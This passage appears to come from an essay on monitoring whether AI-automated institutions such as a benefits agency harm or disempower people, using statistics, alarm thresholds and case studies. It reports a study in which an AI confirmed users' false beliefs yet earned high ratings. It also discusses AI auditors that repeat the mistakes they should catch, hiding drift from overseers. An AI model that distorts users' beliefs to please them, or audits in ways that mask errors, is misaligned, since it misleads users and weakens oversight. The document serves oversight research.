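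The official questions cover time and control poorly. The UN group would count hours of unpaid housework and care, but not the hours people lose to an institution's procedures. None of its 31 indicators covers control over one's life or a say in government. Its two indicators of how well public institutions work are the share of people satisfied with their last experience of public services and the share with confidence in the civil service.

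National figures are also too coarse to show the effect of one agency. If all 18,000 people whom the benefits agency wrongly refused and never paid fell behind on their rent, the share of adults in arrears would rise by 0.04 percentage points in a country of 50 million adults. The monitor should therefore ask a fixed list of the agency's applicants the official questions, word for word, and compare their answers with the national figures.

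Household surveys also miss some of the people it is most important to count. ONS warns that some of its estimates may not represent people living outside private households, such as in communal establishments. Someone who moves into a hostel after an eviction may therefore drop out of a survey meant to measure housing problems.

### Why averages fail

Suppose ten people get part of their income from the benefits agency, and the monitor sets a minimum of $1,000 a month to cover rent and food. These are their monthly incomes, adjusted for inflation, before and after the agency brings in new software:

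| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,050 | 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 | 1,500 | 1,600 | 1,800 | 2,000 | 2,050 |
| After | 1,150 | 700 | 1,300 | 500 | 1,550 | 1,650 | 1,800 | 2,050 | 2,300 | 2,500 |

B and D can no longer cover rent and food, but the usual averages improve.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean income | $1,500 | $1,550 |
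| Median income | $1,450 | $1,600 |
| People below the minimum | 0 | 2 |
| Total shortfall below the minimum | $0 | $800 |
| Income of the worst-off tenth | $1,050 | $500 |

When we count the people below a floor, J's gain can't cancel out D's loss, but the count doesn't show how far below it people are. If D's income fell further, to $100, the count would still be two, but the total shortfall would rise to $1,200. The floor also has to stay fixed. The UN group would hold its poverty line at a baseline, while the UK's measure of relative low income, which put 19.6% of people below the line in the year to March 2025, uses a line that moves with the median. A recession that lowered the median could reduce the UK count without making anybody better off.

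The income of the worst-off tenth doesn't depend on where the monitor sets a floor. But it compares A's income before the change with D's afterwards, because each was the worst-off person at the time, and A's income rose. The monitor has to follow the same ten people to see that one lost $400 a month, another lost $800, and the other eight gained.

Following people over time is expensive, and those in the most trouble are the easiest to lose track of. If D is evicted and the monitor can't find her, the other nine have a mean income of $1,667, only one of them is below the minimum, and the worst-off has $700. All these figures have improved because D is no longer counted. The monitor should report her as missing and give the count below the minimum as "one or two".

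The same people can also have several problems at once. If 10% of applicants are behind on rent, 10% have skipped treatment and 10% can't reach anyone at the agency, 30% of applicants could have one problem each, or 10% could have all three. The UN group includes an index of overlapping deprivations for this reason.

Overall figures can hide losses among poorer people. According to the Federal Reserve, 73% of US adults were at least "doing okay" financially in 2025, the same as in 2024, but among those with family incomes under $25,000, the share fell four points to 45%. In the UK, mean life satisfaction was 7.5 in early 2026, still below the 7.7 of early 2019, but the share of people with low satisfaction was about the same. The decline therefore seems to have been mostly among people who were not at the bottom. A monitor needs to track both the average and the share of people doing badly,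 because the second measure alone would have missed the UK decline.

### Comparing people an institution gains from with people it doesn't

A rise in the number of people below a floor shows that something is wrong, but a recession or bad software could cause it. The argument from dependence leads to a more specific prediction that can be tested directly: institutions will treat people they gain from better than people they don't, and AI will widen the gap by reducing what institutions need from some people before others.

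An insurer gains from customers who pay more in premiums than they claim, and loses money on those with expensive chronic illnesses. A government gains tax from claimants who are likely to return to work, but probably not from the long-term sick. Politicians have more reason to please citizens than foreign residents who can't vote. The monitor should define such groups in advance and keep people in their original group. Otherwise a translator who loses her work to AI would move from one group to the other, and the groups would no longer contain the same kinds of people as at baseline.

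The comparison also has to allow for what each person is entitled to. Sick people naturally make more claims, so comparing how much an insurer spends on each group would reveal little. Comparing how often it wrongly refuses each group is better. In the benefits agency, 10% of refusals were wrong at the baseline and 24% are wrong now. Suppose half the refusals go to people likely to return to work and half to the long-term sick. The same overall rise could come about in two ways:

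| Share of refusals that are wrong | Baseline | Now, if errors rose in proportion | Now, if the sick were hit harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to return to work | 9% | 21.6% | 15% |
| Long-term sick | 11% | 26.4% | 33% |
| Everyone | 10% | 24% | 24% |
| Gap in percentage points | 2 | 4.8 | 18 |
| Ratio | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.2 |

In the middle column, the gap more than doubles only because errors of every kind increase, so the monitor should publish the ratio as well as the gap. In the last column, both the gap and the ratio have grown, as one would expect from the argument from dependence.

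But the last column has another possible explanation. Long-term sick people have thicker files, with medical letters that software may misread, so the agency could be making more mistakes about them without anyone caring less about them. To separate the two explanations, the monitor can submit pairs of fictional claims with the same illness and medical evidence. In each pair, one claimant is 35 with a recent job and the other is 62 and hasn't worked for years, but the rules entitle both to the same payment. If the agency refuses 20 of 200 younger claimants and 44 of 200 older ones, the complexity of the medical evidence can't explain the difference. Age discrimination might, so some pairs should differ only in work history. Repeating the test every year would show whether the gap is widening.

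The gap in wrong refusals can shrink because the better-treated group starts being treated worse. If AI ended the government's need for nearly everyone's work, people once likely to return to work would become as dispensable to it as the long-term sick. Wrong refusals might then reach 33% in both groups, closing the gap, so the monitor also has to track the rate in each group.

Published data only come close to this test. In the Federal Reserve survey, 78% of adults without a disability were at least doing okay financially in 2025, up one point in a year, while the figure for disabled adults fell two points to 56%. The gap grew from about 19 points to 22. A widening gap is the pattern to look for, but these figures describe people's finances rather than how any institution treated them. Many disabled people also work, and rounding could account for part of the three-point change. US health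 insurers denied skilled nursing care much more often to people already living in nursing homes than to everyone else, but part of that gap may reflect medical need, and there is no earlier figure to show whether it is widening.

### Separating the institution's effect from everything else

Even a widening gap could have causes outside the agency, such as rents rising fastest in the towns where many sick people live. The monitor therefore needs to estimate what would have happened without the AI system.

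Suppose 20 of the agency's offices adopt the system and 20 others keep their caseworkers. The monitor asks applicants at both sets of offices, before the change and a year later, whether they are behind on rent.

| | Before | A year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offices that adopted the system | 12% | 19% | +7 |
| Offices that kept caseworkers | 11% | 15% | +4 |

Arrears rose by seven points in the offices that began using the system and by four points in the offices where nothing changed. The system's estimated effect is therefore 7 − 4 = 3 points, or 3,000 people a year if the offices using it handle 100,000 applicants a year. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. A simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the effect as seven points.

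The estimate is reliable only if arrears would otherwise have risen equally in both groups. The monitor can check whether they rose equally in earlier years. If arrears at the adopting offices were already rising two points a year faster, the system probably accounts for only one of the three points. The monitor can also check something the system couldn't affect, such as arrears among people who receive no benefits. If those also rose faster near the adopting offices, the local economy is a likelier cause.

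This estimate needs larger samples than a single percentage does, because it combines the sampling errors of four surveys. With 2,000 people in each survey, the 95% margin of error is about three percentage points, as large as the effect. Halving the margin requires 8,000 people per survey. People at the same office also tend to have similar problems, which widens the margin further.

The same method can measure how the system changes the gap between groups. If the estimated effect is five points for the long-term sick and one point for people likely to return to work, the system has widened the gap by four points. A recession that hit sick people harder everywhere would not produce that result, because it would also affect sick people at the offices that kept caseworkers.

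Large agencies rarely switch every office to a new system at once, so they often create comparison groups without meaning to. An office that switches in March can be compared with one that doesn't switch until September. The monitor should avoid comparing newly switched offices with those that switched earlier, because the system's effect at the earlier offices may still be growing. Subtracting that growth would make the effect at the newly switched offices look too small.

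Managers may also send the system first to the offices they expect to cope best. Drawing lots for the order would easily remove that problem, since some offices have to go first anyway. The agency could also assign individual claims to software or caseworkers at random, much as the trial with child protection workers randomised access to an algorithm. This would give a precise estimate of the effect on decisions, but it would miss harms that affect everyone at an office, such as a jammed phone line.

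None of these designs can detect a change that reaches every office equally. In the example, the method subtracts the four-point rise at the comparison offices as background. If part of that rise happened because the government had less reason to care about claimants anywhere, the method would subtract the effect that gradual disempowerment predicts. Comparisons with other countries might reveal it, but with far less certainty. Once the last office has switched, the agency has no comparison offices left, so the monitor has to collect evidence from office comparisons during the rollout.

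### What happened when Indiana automated its welfare offices

*Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) evaluates a real rollout of this kind. In 2006 the US state of Indiana awarded IBM a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract to help run its welfare system. Online forms and call centres replaced face-to-face meetings with a caseworker who knew the family. The new system reached 59 of the state's 92 counties in three waves between October 2007 and May 2008. The state halted the expansion in January 2009 because of poor performance, and ended the contract that December.

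The failures were mundane. Tens of thousands of calls went unanswered. A single missing document could lead to a refusal, and the notices didn't explain the mistake. One woman lost her health coverage after missing a renewal interview because she was in hospital with terminal cancer, according to court papers that Wu and Meyer cite.

Wu and Meyer compared the automated counties with the others, leaving out the two most populous, which were too different for a fair comparison. They used records of nearly three million recipients, linked to tax data. Enrolment in food stamps (SNAP) had moved in parallel in the two groups of counties for 18 years before automation. One year after automation, enrolment in the automated counties was lower, relative to the rest, by 15% for SNAP, 24% for cash assistance to families (TANF) and 4% for the health programme Medicaid. Four years after the system was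 gone, Medicaid enrolment was still 2% lower.

The comparison counties were essential because the 2008 recession was pushing people onto benefits at the same time. In the counties that switched in the second and third waves, the share of people on food stamps was at most 3% lower six months later. Someone looking only at those counties might have concluded that the system did little harm, even though enrolment was climbing elsewhere.

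The automated system deterred better-off people from applying for food stamps, but it also pushed out needier recipients at renewal. Wu and Meyer found this by separating people who joined the program from people who left. Those who left in the automated counties had 7.9% lower past incomes and 5.1% higher disability rates than those who left elsewhere. Averages across all recipients would also have been misleading here, because recipients in the automated counties, as a group, became slightly poorer and more often disabled relative to those in other counties, which looks like better targeting.

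Wu and Meyer also looked at people who had been enrolled in all three programmes before the change. Over three years, their enrolment fell by 11.5% in cash assistance and 4.2% in food stamps, but hardly changed in Medicaid. Because these were the same people, differences in their abilities or needs can't explain the contrast. Wu and Meyer attribute most of it to the burden of renewal, which is required every six months for cash assistance but usually once a year for Medicaid. They add that Medicaid patients may get more help with the paperwork because hospitals and doctors have an incentive to enrol the uninsured. That fits the argument from dependence, since people kept the benefit that others gained from their having, but the study doesn't separate this effect from that of less frequent renewal.

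The evidence is strong for food stamps and cash assistance but weaker for Medicaid, where the result was no longer statistically significant once Wu and Meyer accounted for whole regions switching together. Some of the people who left the programs may also no longer have qualified. The system was a queue of tasks, a call centre and a scanner, not AI in the current sense, and the state kept the final decision on eligibility throughout. Better software might avoid many of these mistakes, but the case shows that automating the steps before a decision can cut people off even when officials formally make the decision.

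### Why satisfaction scores mislead

Many institutions judge their service by asking users whether they were satisfied. People who gave up before reaching the service don't get the survey, and those who do get it may have learned to expect little. Satisfaction also may not track the outcome people want. In the UK, satisfaction with the healthcare system rose from 50.1% to 57.2% in the year to March 2026. Over the five years to early 2026, the share of adults in good or very good health fell from 75.4% to 70.4%. The health service may well have improved during that last year, and health depends on much besides treatment. But someone who monitored only satisfaction would not know that people's health had got worse.

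Measuring how people fare is harder when they like something that may harm them, as some users seemed to in *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues' study of conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small AI model first screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the potential for distortion in the rest, from "none" to "severe". If the AI confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot, for example, the rating would be "severe". More than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's.

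Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distortion of beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 cases daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

The finding about approval came from a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Potentially distorting conversations got above-average ratings overall, even when users appeared to have adopted a false belief. Ratings fell below average only when users seemed to notice that something had gone wrong. These users had acted on the AI's advice, for example by sending a message it had written, and showed signs of regret, and their ratings were well below average.

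This is good evidence that ratings don't reliably reveal such harm, but weak evidence about how much harm there is. The researchers saw only single conversations. People who rate conversations may differ from other users, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. The study covers only one company's AI, and two of its four authors worked for that company. Sharma and colleagues also found that such conversations became more common among rated interactions during 2025, but couldn't tell whether the AI, its users or the kind of people leaving ratings had changed.

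The same thing could easily happen at a benefits agency. A friendly chatbot wrongly tells a claimant that she doesn't qualify, and she gives it five stars and never learns of the mistake. The monitor could have officials check the cases of 300 people who gave top ratings after the chatbot advised them not to apply. If 60 of them did qualify, the ratings reflect politeness rather than the accuracy of the advice.

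### Comfort without a say

An institution could pass all these tests and still give people no influence over it. Nobody would be below the floor, the long-term sick would fare as well as everyone else, and people's satisfaction would be justified. This combination of satisfaction and lack of influence already exists to some degree. In the UK, 88.6% of adults are satisfied with their accommodation, and 63.8% agree that they have no say in what the government does. The surveys were a month apart, but together they imply that at least half of adults are content with their homes and feel they have no say.

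That is not obviously a problem. Few people want to supervise a benefits agency, and Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to others is often harmless. Someone who gets the right payment every month without filling in a form has gained time and lost very little. A commenter on *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* raises the extreme case of the Culture, the society in Iain Banks's novels where humans live pleasantly under AI "Minds" they have no power over, and asks whether those people are empowered, pets or both.

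Some people would happily live in the Culture, Iain M. Banks's fictional society run by benevolent AIs, and others would object to having so little control there, however well they lived. Measurement can't settle that disagreement. But control also has a practical use, because people need it to defend their payments. The monitor should therefore publish welfare and control separately instead of combining them in one index.

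Asking people whether they feel they have a say is only a start. The share of UK adults who felt they had no say fell from 69.2% in June 2025 to 63.8% in April 2026, but ONS cautions that local elections, then weeks away, may have affected the April answers. Turnout at the 2024 general election was 59.7%, the lowest since 2001.

A more informative check is whether people can take back a decision they have handed over. If the benefits agency pays everyone automatically, the monitor could follow 200 recipients each year who report a mistake in their payment, and count how many get it corrected within a month. If 190 succeed in the first year and 120 five years later, people have lost control, even if mistakes have become so rare that hardly anyone else has noticed.

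## Setting alarm levels and keeping the numbers honest

The benefits agency's quarterly figures will go up and down even if its service never changes, so the monitor has to decide in advance how large a rise should trigger an alarm. If the level is too low, the monitor will spend its time investigating random changes, but if it is too high, thousands of people may lose payments before anyone acts.

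### Telling drift from chance

Each quarter, the monitor has officials re-decide a random sample of 400 of the agency's 25,000 refusals. At the 10% baseline, the standard error (the typical distance between the sample figure and the true one) is 1.5 percentage points. Factory quality control commonly sets the alarm three standard errors above the baseline, which here is 14.5%.

The agency's true error rate rises by one point a quarter, so it passes 14.5% in the fifth quarter, when it reaches 15%. The alarm may go off earlier or later by chance. The probability that it has gone off is about 50% by the fourth quarter and about 80% by the fifth.

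Re-deciding 1,600 refusals halves the standard error and lowers the alarm level to 12.25%, which the true rate passes in the third quarter. By the end of that quarter, the agency has wrongly refused 1,500 more people than it would have at the baseline rate, compared with 3,750 by the end of the fifth. If each case takes two hours and each official has 360 hours a quarter for this work, the larger sample needs about nine officials instead of two.

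### Adding up small rises

An alarm that treats each quarter separately is slow to detect a small, lasting rise. Suppose the error rate settles at 11.5%, one standard error above the baseline. The sample figure then has only about a 2% chance of exceeding 14.5% in any given quarter, so the alarm takes an average of 44 quarters, or 11 years, to go off.

A cumulative-sum chart keeps a running total of the deviations instead. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains two adjustments that make the total usable. Each quarter the monitor subtracts a small allowance, called the reference value, so that the total tends to fall when nothing has changed. If the total drops below zero, the monitor resets it to zero, so that old good results can't offset new bad ones:

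new total = max(0, old total + z − k)

In this formula, z is the latest deviation from the baseline, measured in standard errors, and k is the reference value. The best k is half the rise that is most important to detect, so k = 0.5 for a rise of one standard error. The alarm goes off when the total exceeds a threshold, here 5.

| Quarter | Wrong refusals among 400 | Error rate | z | Running total |
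|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 12.0% | 1.33 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 38 | 9.5% | −0.33 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 50 | 12.5% | 1.67 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 52 | 13.0% | 2.00 | 2.67 |
| 5 | 46 | 11.5% | 1.00 | 3.17 |
| 6 | 56 | 14.0% | 2.67 | 5.33 |

No quarter reaches 14.5%, but the total passes 5 in the sixth.

If the true rate stays one standard error above the baseline, the total rises by about half a point a quarter and reaches 5 in about ten quarters. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives an average wait of 10.38 periods for the cumulative alarm and 43.89 for the simple one. The agency would wrongly refuse about 3,900 extra people before the cumulative alarm went off and about 16,500 before the simple one did.

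The simple alarm detects a sudden rise of three standard errors in 2 periods on average, compared with 2.57 for the cumulative chart, so quality controllers often run both. The cumulative chart also has little advantage when drift is as fast as the agency's. If every sample matched the true rate exactly, a rise of one point a quarter would set off both alarms in the fifth quarter. A rise of 0.25 points a quarter would set off the cumulative alarm in the 11th quarter and the simple one in the 19th.

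Both alarms depend on an accurate baseline. A baseline estimated from 1,600 cases has a standard error of 0.75 percentage points, so the true starting rate could easily have been 10.75% when the monitor recorded 10%. According to *XCHART Statement*, in the documentation for the SAS statistics software, an error of that size would cut the average time between false alarms on the cumulative chart from 931 periods to 38.

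The standard tables also assume that one quarter's deviation doesn't affect the next. A backlog of claims could easily break that assumption. In an example from Bourazas, half of each period's deviation carries over to the next, and the average time between false alarms falls from 200 periods to 38. The usual remedy is to model the normal pattern first, then chart only the model's prediction errors.

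### What a false alarm costs

A false alarm takes up investigators' time and can lead an agency to change software that was working. After several of them, managers may stop responding. The monitor can compare alarms by how often each would go off if nothing had changed. These figures are for alarms that respond only to rises:

| Alarm | Average quarters between false alarms | Average quarters to detect a lasting rise of one standard error |
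|---|---|---|
| Simple, at three standard errors | 741 | 44 |
| Simple, at two standard errors | 44 | 6.3 |
| Cumulative, threshold 5 | 931 | 10.4 |
| Cumulative, threshold 3 | 118 | 6.4 |

The textbook's own figures for false alarms, 370 and 465, are half as large because its charts respond to falls as well.

An alarm limit of three standard errors may suit a factory that takes a measurement every minute, but is probably too cautious for an agency that produces one figure a quarter. A cumulative alarm with a threshold of 3 would give one false alarm about every 30 years and detect the small rise in just over a year and a half. The simple alarm at two standard errors detects the rise just as fast but gives nearly three times as many false alarms.

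If the monitor charts all seven indicators in each of 40 offices, the 280 charts together would give a false alarm every five or six weeks with a threshold of 3, or about every ten months with a threshold of 5. A sensible compromise is to use the more sensitive threshold of 3 for the few indicators that matter most and 5 for the rest.

After the agency repairs a fault, the monitor has reason to be more alert because the repair may have failed. Restarting the cumulative total at 2.5 instead of zero cuts the average time to detect a rise of one standard error from 10.4 periods to 6.35. In the textbook's two-way version, the average time between false alarms falls only from 465 periods to 430.

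### Combining indicators

The monitor's four main indicators are now the human share of income, the effective approval share, the remedy rate and a welfare outcome such as rent arrears. Averaging them into one score would let strong results offset weak ones, as in the country indices. Suppose the remedy rate worsens by four standard errors while the other three indicators each improve by one. The average worsens by only a quarter of a standard error, so the combined alarm does not go off, although a separate alarm for the remedy rate would have gone off at once.

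A composite is useful when all the indicators get slightly worse together. If all four worsen by one standard error and their chance errors are independent, those errors partly cancel out in the average. A simple alarm on the composite would then take about six quarters to go off, compared with about 11 for the first of four separate alarms. The monitor can therefore keep a composite as an extra alarm, as long as it doesn't replace the separate ones.

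*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (Ahn, 2026) proposes a two-stage rule for evaluating uses of AI. The evaluator first excludes any use that fails a minimum standard of rights, then weighs other criteria against each other. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment, but its rule would suit the benefits agency. For example, the monitor could raise an alarm whenever more than 1% of claimants are still waiting for a decision after the legal deadline, however good the agency's other figures are.

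Another option is to raise an alarm when any two of the four indicators give a warning. Suppose each has a 5% chance of a false warning in any quarter. If they are independent, this rule will produce a false alarm about once every 71 quarters, compared with about once every five if a single warning were enough.

But the indicators are not independent. A recession could reduce earnings, overload the tribunal and raise rent arrears at once. If a shared shock sets off all four warnings in 4% of quarters, and separate causes bring each indicator's warning rate to 5%, the two-of-four rule gives a false alarm about once in 25 quarters.

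Correlation can also make real drift harder to detect. If drift gives each indicator a 50% chance of a warning, two or more indicators will give warnings in 69% of quarters if the indicators are independent, but in only 50% if they always move together. Shared data can correlate indicators just as a shared shock can. The wrong-refusal rate and the remedy rate both come from independent re-decision, so one careless team of officials could set off both warnings. The monitor should count warnings from the same data as a single warning.

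Timing is also a problem, because leading indicators may give a warning a year before lagging ones. The monitor could count every warning from the past four quarters, but if the indicators are independent, this would raise the chance of a false alarm at any given time from 1.4% to about 16%, so each warning would need a stricter level. A very large change in one indicator should also be enough to set off the alarm by itself. Otherwise, the agency could stop correcting its mistakes altogether without setting it off.

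### Do institutions slow down before a tipping point?

Ordinary alarms detect a change after it has begun, but a warning before an irreversible change would be more valuable. Moon and Boudreaux cite several theories in which human decision-making erodes past a threshold, after which people no longer have the skills, institutions or political standing to recover it. They suggest their coalition measures could reveal an accelerating decline, but they have no data on whether any signal comes before the threshold.

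Researchers in physics and ecology have studied one candidate, critical slowing down. Some systems recover more and more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point, as a ball rolls back more slowly in a valley that is getting flatter. In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), Carpenter and colleagues describe adding predatory fish to a lake over three years to destabilise its food web, with a neighbouring lake as a comparison. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the change was complete.

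The evidence from human affairs is weaker. Guttal and colleagues (2016) examined stock markets before major crashes and found that prices became more variable, but found no critical slowing down. In psychology, van de Leemput and colleagues (2014) reported that people whose moods recovered more slowly were more likely to move into or out of depression. That result comes from comparing different people, so it doesn't show that a doctor could predict when a change was coming by following one patient. Neither study examined an institution that makes decisions about people.

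The benefits agency would also struggle to measure the signal. Let φ be the share of a disturbance that remains after one period. If φ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, disturbances last longer and the variance of the figures roughly quadruples. But with 14 quarterly figures, an estimate of 0.5 has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.45, so the true value could be almost anything between 0 and 1. Four years of weekly figures would reduce the margin to about ±0.12, but φ could change a lot in that time.

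Many harmful changes involve no tipping point. An agency's error rate can rise by the same amount every quarter without its recovery from disruptions slowing first. Recovery can also slow for ordinary reasons, such as a staff cut. A monitor who relied on slowing recovery as a warning sign could miss real drift and warn of tipping points that don't exist.

Recovery time is still worth recording because claimants face delays until the backlog clears. If the backlog after each January's rush takes four weeks to clear one year, six the next and nine the year after, people are waiting longer and the agency has less spare capacity for the next shock. Those are good enough reasons to investigate, even without a theory about tipping points.

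### When the measure becomes the target

The alarms described so far depend on honest figures. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once officials use it for control. This is now known as Goodhart's law, and it also threatens planted-error tests. The psychologist Donald Campbell made a broader claim about public services, now called Campbell's law. The more people rely on a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the service it is supposed to monitor.

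In 2014 the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for military veterans, examined a sample of 226 new patients in Phoenix. Official data put their average wait for a first primary care appointment at 24 days, but the inspector general found that it was 115 days. Another 1,700 veterans were waiting without being on the official list. Managers gained from figures that hid the delays, because reported waiting times were one of the factors in their bonuses and pay rises.

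Each of the four main indicators has a similar weakness. The human share of income, for example, could rise if companies credited their profits to personal accounts that nobody can draw on for 30 years. In the economy where companies and other bodies keep 40% of income, crediting half of that to people would raise the human share from 60% to 80%, although people could not yet spend the added money. Counting only income that people can spend this year would prevent this, but it would also leave out some genuine pension savings.

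Reviewers at the benefits agency could mark every doubtful refusal "more information needed" to raise the effective approval share. If each of these marks counted as a stop, the catch rate might rise from 60% to 90% while claimants waited months for any decision. The monitor would have to count a stop only when the claimant gets the right payment on time.

The agency could raise its remedy rate by making more mistakes and quickly reversing them. In the latest year, it corrected 6,000 of 24,000 wrong refusals, or 25%. Suppose its software also wrongly refused 20,000 more people and reversed those refusals the next day. The agency would then have corrected 26,000 of 44,000, or 59%. The same 18,000 people would still be unpaid, and another 20,000 would have received a frightening letter. Publishing the number of uncorrected refusals beside the rate would expose this.

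Welfare figures can improve at the expense of the people furthest below the minimum. Among the ten people whose incomes the monitor followed, B had $700 a month and D had $500, and the minimum was $1,000. If the agency moves $300 from D to B, the number of people below the minimum falls from two to one. But the total shortfall stays at $800, and the lowest income, D's, falls from $500 to $200, so the monitor should publish those figures too.

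### Pressure on the people who count

Numbers can also become unreliable when the people who produce them face political pressure. The US labour share comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). President Donald Trump dismissed its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, on 1 August 2025. That day's jobs report showed that employers had added 73,000 jobs in July, and it cut the figures for the previous two months by nearly 260,000, according to Bloomberg News' *Trump Fires Labor Statistics Head, Prompting Concerns About Data*. Trump accused McEntarfer of manipulating the figures but offered no evidence. The American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025) notes that the commissioner does not help produce the job estimates and sees them only shortly before their release.

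Revisions to job estimates are normal. *Recent Developments in Current Employment Statistics* (Manning and Mance) explains that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics usually has only 9 to 16 days to collect data for its first estimate, and that it takes at least a year to start collecting data from new firms. *Federal Statistics* (2026), from GAO, the office that audits the US government for Congress, reports that the response rate in 2024 rose from about 60% at the first release to 90% at the third. The bureau first estimated that employers added 187,000 jobs in July 2023, then changed the figure to 157,000, 236,000, 184,000 and finally 148,000. A benefits monitor should announce the usual size of its revisions in advance, so that a politician can't easily present a routine correction as fraud.

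Mutikani (2026) reports in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* that there is no evidence anyone manipulated the figures after the dismissal. Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni, a critic of the bureau, as successor, but withdrew the nomination after some Republicans opposed it. In August 2026 the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, an economist from inside the bureau, by 51 votes to 47. Hours earlier, the bureau had published its largest downward revisions since the ones that led to the dismissal. The bureau has continued to publish unwelcome numbers, including a loss of 6,000 jobs for November in BLS's *The Employment Situation* (2026).

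The damage to the bureau's capacity is easier to see. Mutikani cites an estimate that more than a third of its senior positions were vacant at the start of 2026. The bureau had also reduced the sample for its consumer price index and stopped publishing about 350 producer price indexes. During a 43-day government shutdown, nobody collected the data for October 2025's unemployment rate, so that month will always be missing. The administration has also abolished three committees that gave technical advice on the jobs report, and GAO found that the bureau had no plan to replace them.

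The economist Heidi Shierholz told Bloomberg Tax, in *Trump's BLS Pick to Contend With Leadership Vacuum, Staff Losses*, that whistleblowers would expose actual meddling, and that lost trust and resources might do more lasting harm. The evidence so far fits that view, but whistleblowing depends on experienced staff who would notice meddling and feel safe reporting it. The administration plans to remove job protections from an estimated 50,000 federal employees, and Erica Groshen, a former BLS commissioner, fears that these will include people who produce statistics.

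### When people stop answering

Statistical offices also depend on the public to answer surveys. The response rate for the US household survey used to calculate the unemployment rate fell to 64% in November 2025, the lowest in recent history, according to Brookings' *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys*. *USDA data shortcomings create 'circular problem' for farmers* (Yarrow, 2026) reports that a US survey of farmers' planting plans had a record low response rate of 37.6% in March 2026.

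A low response rate does not by itself make a result wrong. BLS cautions that response rates are a poor guide to nonresponse bias, the error caused when people who answer differ from people who don't. Suppose 20% of the benefits agency's applicants are behind on rent. If 50% of them answer a survey, compared with 70% of everyone else, 15% of respondents will be behind on rent. If both groups become a fifth less likely to answer, the figure stays at 15%. But if the response rate falls only among people behind on rent, from 50% to 35%, the figure drops to 11% even though the true share is still 20%. The overall response rate barely changes, from 66% to 63%.

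Nonresponse has affected the jobs and income data from the same US household survey differently. GAO says studies by agency staff found that falling response had limited effects on the accuracy of the survey's data for the jobs report. But the Census Bureau's *Using Administrative Data to Evaluate Nonresponse Bias* (2025) says that nonresponse has biased the survey's income and poverty estimates. The survey showed Hispanic median income rising 5.5% in 2024, while a larger survey with a better response rate showed a rise of 1.8%. CBPP, a US poverty research organisation, thinks nonresponse may explain the gap. The monitor therefore can't assume that a survey that measures jobs well will measure poverty equally well.

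### When AI systems judge AI systems

An agency that automates its decisions may also automate the statistics about them, using AI to re-decide refusals, classify complaints and write the quarterly report. This has advantages, since software could check every refusal instead of a sample of 400, and an official who fears dismissal may be reluctant to report bad news.

But an AI auditor, like an AI appeal judge, may repeat the mistakes it is supposed to find. Suppose 24% of refusals are wrong and the auditor repeats 60% of those mistakes. It reports that 9.6% of refusals are wrong, which is just below the 10% baseline, so no alarm goes off. Checking more cases with the same auditor would only make the wrong figure more precise.

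Officials can correct this by re-deciding a random sample of the same cases. Suppose the AI checks 10,000 refusals and officials re-decide 400 of them. In those 400, officials find that 24% are wrong and the AI finds 9.6%, so the monitor adds the difference of 14.4 points to the AI's overall figure. The corrected estimate has a standard error of about 1.8 points, compared with 2.1 from the officials' 400 cases alone, so the AI has saved little work. If the AI and the officials disagreed on only 2% of cases, the standard error would be about 0.8 points. AI auditing is therefore most useful where people have already found it accurate, and they have to keep checking because the next software update could make it less accurate.

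AI could also hide drift by filling in missing survey answers. Suppose 40% of applicants don't respond, and software predicts their answers from earlier years, when 12% of applicants were behind on rent. If the share behind on rent rises to 22% among both those who respond and those who don't, the published figure is only 18%. The monitor should publish the result from real answers separately and visit some of the people who didn't respond.

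Automation also weakens the protection that Shierholz expects from whistleblowers. When 50 people produce a statistic, several may notice that someone has changed the method, but if two people maintain the software that produces it, there may be nobody else to notice. The monitor therefore needs to save the original data, the software version and every change to the instructions, and have outsiders reproduce a few of the published figures each year.

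### Defences and what they cost

The most basic defence is to separate the people who produce the numbers from the people whose performance they measure. A monitor needs its own staff, its own legal right to see case files, and a budget set for several years, so that a minister can't punish one critical report with a cut. A separate monitor costs money that could have paid caseworkers. Its independence also makes it harder to correct if it is careless, so it needs outside reviewers.

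Announcing methods, release dates and alarm levels in advance makes it harder to change them after a bad result. Matsumoto told senators that career staff would approve any change to the bureau's data or methods, and that the bureau would announce it beforehand with the supporting research. But fixed methods can keep a poor measure in use, and staff who know how the monitor measures their work can tailor their work to it. The monitor could run the old and new methods together for a year before switching, though it would have to pay for both.

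Some checks should stay unpredictable. The monitor can publish the general method but choose at random which offices and types of claim to examine, and reveal the choice only after the quarter ends. Agencies can fairly object to secret tests because they can't challenge evidence they haven't seen, so the monitor should release the full results before anyone uses them to punish managers.

A second data source can reveal errors in the first. The US survey of employers covers about 26% of employment, and every year the Bureau of Labor Statistics corrects it against unemployment insurance records that cover about 97%. The benefits monitor could similarly compare the rent arrears people report with court records of evictions. But court records arrive late, and linking them to benefit files threatens privacy. Some claimants may stop applying if they think the agency can see their court cases.

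Making surveys easier to answer would help too, but it takes time and money. The Census Bureau and BLS plan to let households answer the employment survey online from 2027, although officials told GAO that funding limits may delay the full introduction.

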